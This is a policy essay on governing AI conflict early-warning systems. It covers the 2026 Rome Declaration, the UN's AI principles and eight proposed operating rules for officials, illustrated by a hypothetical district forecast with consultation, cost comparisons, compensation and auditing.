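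In July 2026, participants in a meeting at the Vatican and in Rome signed the Global Nobel Laureates Assembly's *Humanity at the Threshold* (2026), known as the Rome Declaration. Taboada and Torres Fonseca (2026), in *Nobel Prize winners sign the Rome Declaration*, report that more than 30 laureates attended. The signatories want a treaty against "reckless integration" of AI into nuclear command systems and a coordinated slowdown in developing the most advanced AI. They also want developers to publish the principles that guide their models and to be liable if the models do not follow them. Published principles would give victims a standard to cite in court, but a developer could limit its liability by keeping them vague.

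The declaration promises to promote uses of AI that advance peace and calls for shared data on nuclear weapons and other threats, but it contains little else about AI for peace. IPS's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Humanity* (2026) quotes a more specific suggestion from the physicist Karen Hallberg, who told the meeting that AI could help monitor whether states keep their international commitments. The declaration does not use the word "dignity", although its signatories praise *Magnifica Humanitas* and demand respect for human rights. IPS's *From Castel Gandolfo to Campidoglio* (2026) nevertheless describes it as a call for cooperation based on human dignity.

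The UN's principles are more useful to someone running a warning system. In 2022 the heads of the UN's organisations endorsed ten principles for how those organisations use AI. Under these principles, staff should define a system's purpose, protect people's data, involve those affected and make sure that a human or a legal entity is responsible for decisions based on AI. They generally may not leave life-and-death decisions, or others affecting people's fundamental rights, to AI systems. This combines the responsibility claim and part of the dignity claim in one rule. However, the principles do not bind a government that receives a UN forecast.

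*Democracy in the Digital Age* (Ryan, 2025), a brief for the Toda Peace Institute, puts more emphasis on the people who have to live with the results. It gives the example of Brazil, where data errors and algorithmic bias led automated welfare systems to exclude people who were entitled to help. A draft AI law there includes a right of appeal. In Colombia, victims' groups used digital platforms to send proposals to the peace negotiators. Ryan wants independent oversight bodies that can enforce their decisions.

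### Eight operating rules

The table turns these principles into eight rules for what an official must do when a warning arrives. Requirements marked "Inferred" follow from the arguments about dignity and responsibility but go beyond the proposals.

| Rule | From a source | Inferred |
|---|---|---|
| **State the purpose** | UN principles | List the forbidden uses too, such as arrests and targeting |
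| **Give no individual a risk score** | None, though the UN principles protect privacy | The whole rule |
| **Protect data** | UN principles | Collect totals for an area when names are unnecessary |
| **Give affected communities a part** | UN principles, Ryan | Show residents a draft of the warning |
| **Let people contest a warning** | Marwala wants forecasts to be "contestable" | Answer every objection by a deadline |
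| **Name an official who must respond** | None | The whole rule |
| **Record the reasons** | Marwala wants an audit trail for the model | Record the official's reasons as well |
| **Remedy harm** | UN principles require an investigation and action; Ryan wants redress | Pay compensation without requiring proof of fault |

The ban on individual risk scores comes from the dignity argument that a score must not replace evidence of what a person has done. The duty to respond comes from the responsibility claim. When Dallaire sent his warning about Rwanda, no rule required any of the officials who received it to decide by a certain date and explain the decision.

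### A warning about one district

Suppose a UN regional office monitors a district where farmers and cattle herders compete for land and water. The chance of an attack killing at least 25 people in the next three months is normally 4%. This month the model's estimate is 20%, and the office's guidelines call for extra military patrols at that level.

The office's statement of purpose allows it to use forecasts for mediation, aid and the protection of civilians, but not for arrests or military targeting. The national police wanted forecasts that would help them make arrests, so they refused to share their incident reports. The model behind this warning therefore has less data and probably makes somewhat worse forecasts.

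A phone company offered to identify every customer who had travelled to the border at night. An analyst could have used these records to list possible fighters, but the list would also have included smugglers, traders and people visiting relatives. The office accepted only daily totals for each part of the district. It deletes any total below 50, so it could miss a group of 30 gunmen. Totals can still expose a community if only herders live in one part of the district, so the office keeps the totals confidential.

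Before the warning goes to the responsible official, staff show a draft to six farmers and six herders. They meet the two groups separately, pay them for their time and keep their names secret. One participant notices that the database lists the same clash twice, from reports in different languages. When staff remove the duplicate, the forecast falls to 15%. Both groups also mention that a landowner fenced off a well last month, which is not in the data. The consultation takes two days and puts the participants at some risk because their neighbours may think they are informers.

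The herders' association objects that the draft describes "herder militias" as the threat. The model predicts deaths in a place, not who would cause them, so the office removes the phrase. The district governor objects that any warning will frighten traders away. Staff record his objection and reply that it concerns the consequences of publishing the warning, not whether the warning is accurate. They keep the warning but delay publication until the official has decided what to do.

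The office's deputy head then has three days to respond in writing. She considers two options using estimates from her staff, who expect about 40 deaths if an attack happens.

| | Mediation over the well | Extra patrols |
|---|---|---|
| **Cost** | $60,000 | $450,000 |
| **Share of attacks prevented** | 20% | 30% |
| **Expected deaths prevented at 15%** | 1.2 | 1.8 |
| **Cost per death prevented** | $50,000 | $250,000 |

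The patrols would save more lives in this district, so she cannot turn them down just because mediation is cheaper. But a neighbouring district has a 30% chance of a similar attack, and the same patrols would prevent about 3.6 deaths there. She sends the mediator to the first district and the patrols to the second. She writes down these figures, the doubts about them and the conditions that would change her mind.

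Comparing numbers of deaths in this way does not violate anyone's dignity, because she is deciding whom to help with limited means, not harming some people to benefit others. Without correcting the forecast, she would have followed the guidelines and sent the patrols to the first district, even though the danger was greater in the neighboring one. The residents' correction therefore mattered more than the small change from 20% to 15% suggests.

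Three weeks later, the police get hold of the warning and seize 60 cattle from herder families, claiming this will prevent an attack. The statement of purpose bound the UN office but not the police. The office protests and stops sending the police its warnings. It also pays the families $30,000, or $500 an animal, from a fund for people harmed by its forecasts. The families do not have to prove that anyone in the office made a mistake.

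Victims of UN mistakes have struggled to get compensation. In 2010, UN peacekeepers brought cholera to Haiti, where it killed about 10,000 people. Victims sued in the United States, but the courts held that the UN was immune. The UN apologised in 2016 and promised a $400 million programme, but governments contributed only a small part of the money. A warning office would therefore need to set money aside before it issued its first forecast.

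### Who gets to see a warning

Publishing a warning can stigmatise a district or provoke the violence it predicts, but residents cannot contest a warning they have not seen. The office in the example shares a draft with a few residents before publishing it. This would not work if armed groups controlled the district and would punish anyone who attended the meetings. The office might then have to consult people who have fled, whose information could be out of date.

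Information that officials collect to protect people can also help an attacker. During the war in Syria, the UN gave Russia the coordinates of hospitals and other civilian sites so that its forces and their Syrian allies would avoid them. Aircraft later bombed some of these sites. A UN inquiry found it highly probable that the Syrian government or its allies carried out several of the attacks, though it did not establish that they used the coordinates to choose their targets.

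In the district example, the patrol schedule might be more dangerous than the forecast because it reveals which villages have no protection. The office can publish the chance of violence and keep the schedule secret, but a general could still use the forecast to find a weak point. Mathen and Sharma (2025), in *Re-Programming Peace*, warn that powerful actors may use AI tools for peace to pursue their own interests, which would damage trust in the peace process. This risk would make Werner's strict separation from the armed forces hard to maintain. Giovanardi notes that the same technology often serves both civilian and military purposes.

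Governments also have reasons to withhold their own data, since reports of unrest can reveal where a government is weak. ACCORD lists state control over data and a shortage of comprehensive datasets among the obstacles to using AI for conflict prevention in Africa. Marwala's data spaces could help if governments got something in return for contributing.

The monitoring network for the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty is a partial precedent. More than 300 stations around the world monitor for nuclear explosions, and all participating states can see the data. The network has detected every nuclear test that North Korea has announced, although the treaty has never entered into force. A government cannot easily hide an earthquake-sized explosion from its neighbours' sensors, but a data space would contain only what governments chose to share, and they could hide a massacre in a remote district.

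### Explanations and delay

Marwala's hybrid of a complex model and a simple one has a weakness that the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin described in 2019. If the simple explanation always matched the complex model, the complex model would be unnecessary. Otherwise, the explanation must sometimes be wrong about why the model issued a warning, and the user may not know when. An official told that food prices raised the risk might send grain when the model was responding to recent killings.

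High agreement between the two models can be misleading too. The conflict model in the earlier example issued 58 warnings for 1,000 country-months. A simple model that never issued a warning would agree with it 94% of the time but explain none of its warnings.

Rudin advises using a model that people can understand from the start whenever the stakes are high. In conflict forecasting, this could reduce accuracy only slightly, because simple rules have often done almost as well as complex models. When a complex model is better, the office should show the official how the forecast changes when staff alter an input, as the forecast did when they removed the duplicate clash. This would not prove what causes violence in the district.

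Following the rules also takes time. In the district example, the consultation and the official's decision take up to five days. If an attack is equally likely at any point in the three months, a five-day delay would remove about 6% of the benefit (5 of 90 days of protection). But if most of the danger falls in the next ten days, the same delay could remove half.

For urgent warnings, the deputy head should therefore be able to act before consulting, as long as she chooses steps she can easily reverse, such as sending a mediator or moving food closer. The consultation would follow within days. She should not be able to use the urgent procedure to order arrests or close a border. *The Politics of Speed* (Marwala, 2026) argues that wisdom in conflict requires taking the necessary time. That is right for irreversible steps, but people waiting for help need some decisions to be made quickly.

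Careful review has rarely been the main cause of delay. For more than a year, researchers at Yale University used satellite images to warn that paramilitaries might massacre civilians in El Fasher, a besieged city in Sudan. The paramilitaries captured the city in October 2025 and killed thousands of people. Governments had plenty of time to check the evidence, but none had a duty to respond to it.

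### When principles are decoration

An organisation can adopt good principles without changing what its staff do. The UN refugee agency already had a data-protection policy when it collected personal data from Rohingya refugees in Bangladesh, but Human Rights Watch reported in 2021 that it had not properly informed them how others might use the data. Bangladesh then gave details of at least 830,000 people to Myanmar, the country they had fled, so that Myanmar could assess them for return. The agency denied wrongdoing and said it had asked for consent.

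The number of AI projects the UN has to supervise rose from 406 in 2023 to 729 in 2024, according to ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), though most had nothing to do with war. UN CEB (2025), the board that brings together the heads of UN organisations, warns that separate agencies may duplicate one another's work. The mandate of the working group that coordinated the ten principles ended in October 2025, according to UN CEB's *Artificial intelligence*. Other UN bodies continue to work on AI, but an official in a regional office may still not know who would check whether she followed the principles.

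Research centres can help her apply them. UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, is launching a centre on AI, peace and security, and UNIDIR's *A new home for AI governance* acknowledges a gap between policy discussions and practice. But advice is different from enforcement, and Ryan warns that oversight may become symbolic without the power to enforce decisions. For a warning office, fairly modest powers could be enough. An auditor would be hard to ignore if she could suspend a data source or stop the release of forecasts.

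### Checking that officials follow the rules

An auditor could begin with the records. If an office issued 40 warnings in a year, the auditor could count how many got a written answer on time, how many drew objections and how many changed as a result. The auditor would have reason to look more closely at an office that answered all 40 but never changed one after an objection, or at an official who used the urgent procedure for most of her decisions.

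Staff can keep tidy records without taking the rules seriously, so the auditor should also test what they do. She could add a duplicate clash to a copy of the database and see whether anyone notices. She could ask for forecasts on behalf of a police force that wants to make arrests, and see whether staff refuse. She should also interview residents without the office's staff present, because people who depend on an organisation for food may be reluctant to criticise it.

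Finding out whether the warnings make a district more peaceful would be much harder. Suppose prompt mediation lowers the chance of a serious attack after a warning from 15% to 12%. To have a good chance of detecting that difference, researchers would need about 2,000 warnings followed by mediation and another 2,000 without it. An office with 40 warnings a year would take about 100 years to collect that many. Several organisations would have to pool their records for many years, which is another reason to record every decision in the same way.

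They would also have to agree on what counts as success. Giovanardi compares five measures of peace, ranging from an index of political violence to measures of trust and cooperation. The choice of measure can change the result. For example, patrols might reduce deaths in one district but push armed men into three others, making violence less deadly but more widespread. Researchers should choose their measures before seeing the results, and residents should have a say in the choice.

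The auditor could test the promise of a remedy by choosing ten families harmed by a warning and finding out whether they knew they could complain, how long they waited for an answer and what they received. If most had never heard of the compensation fund, the office would not be following the rule, however much money the fund contained.
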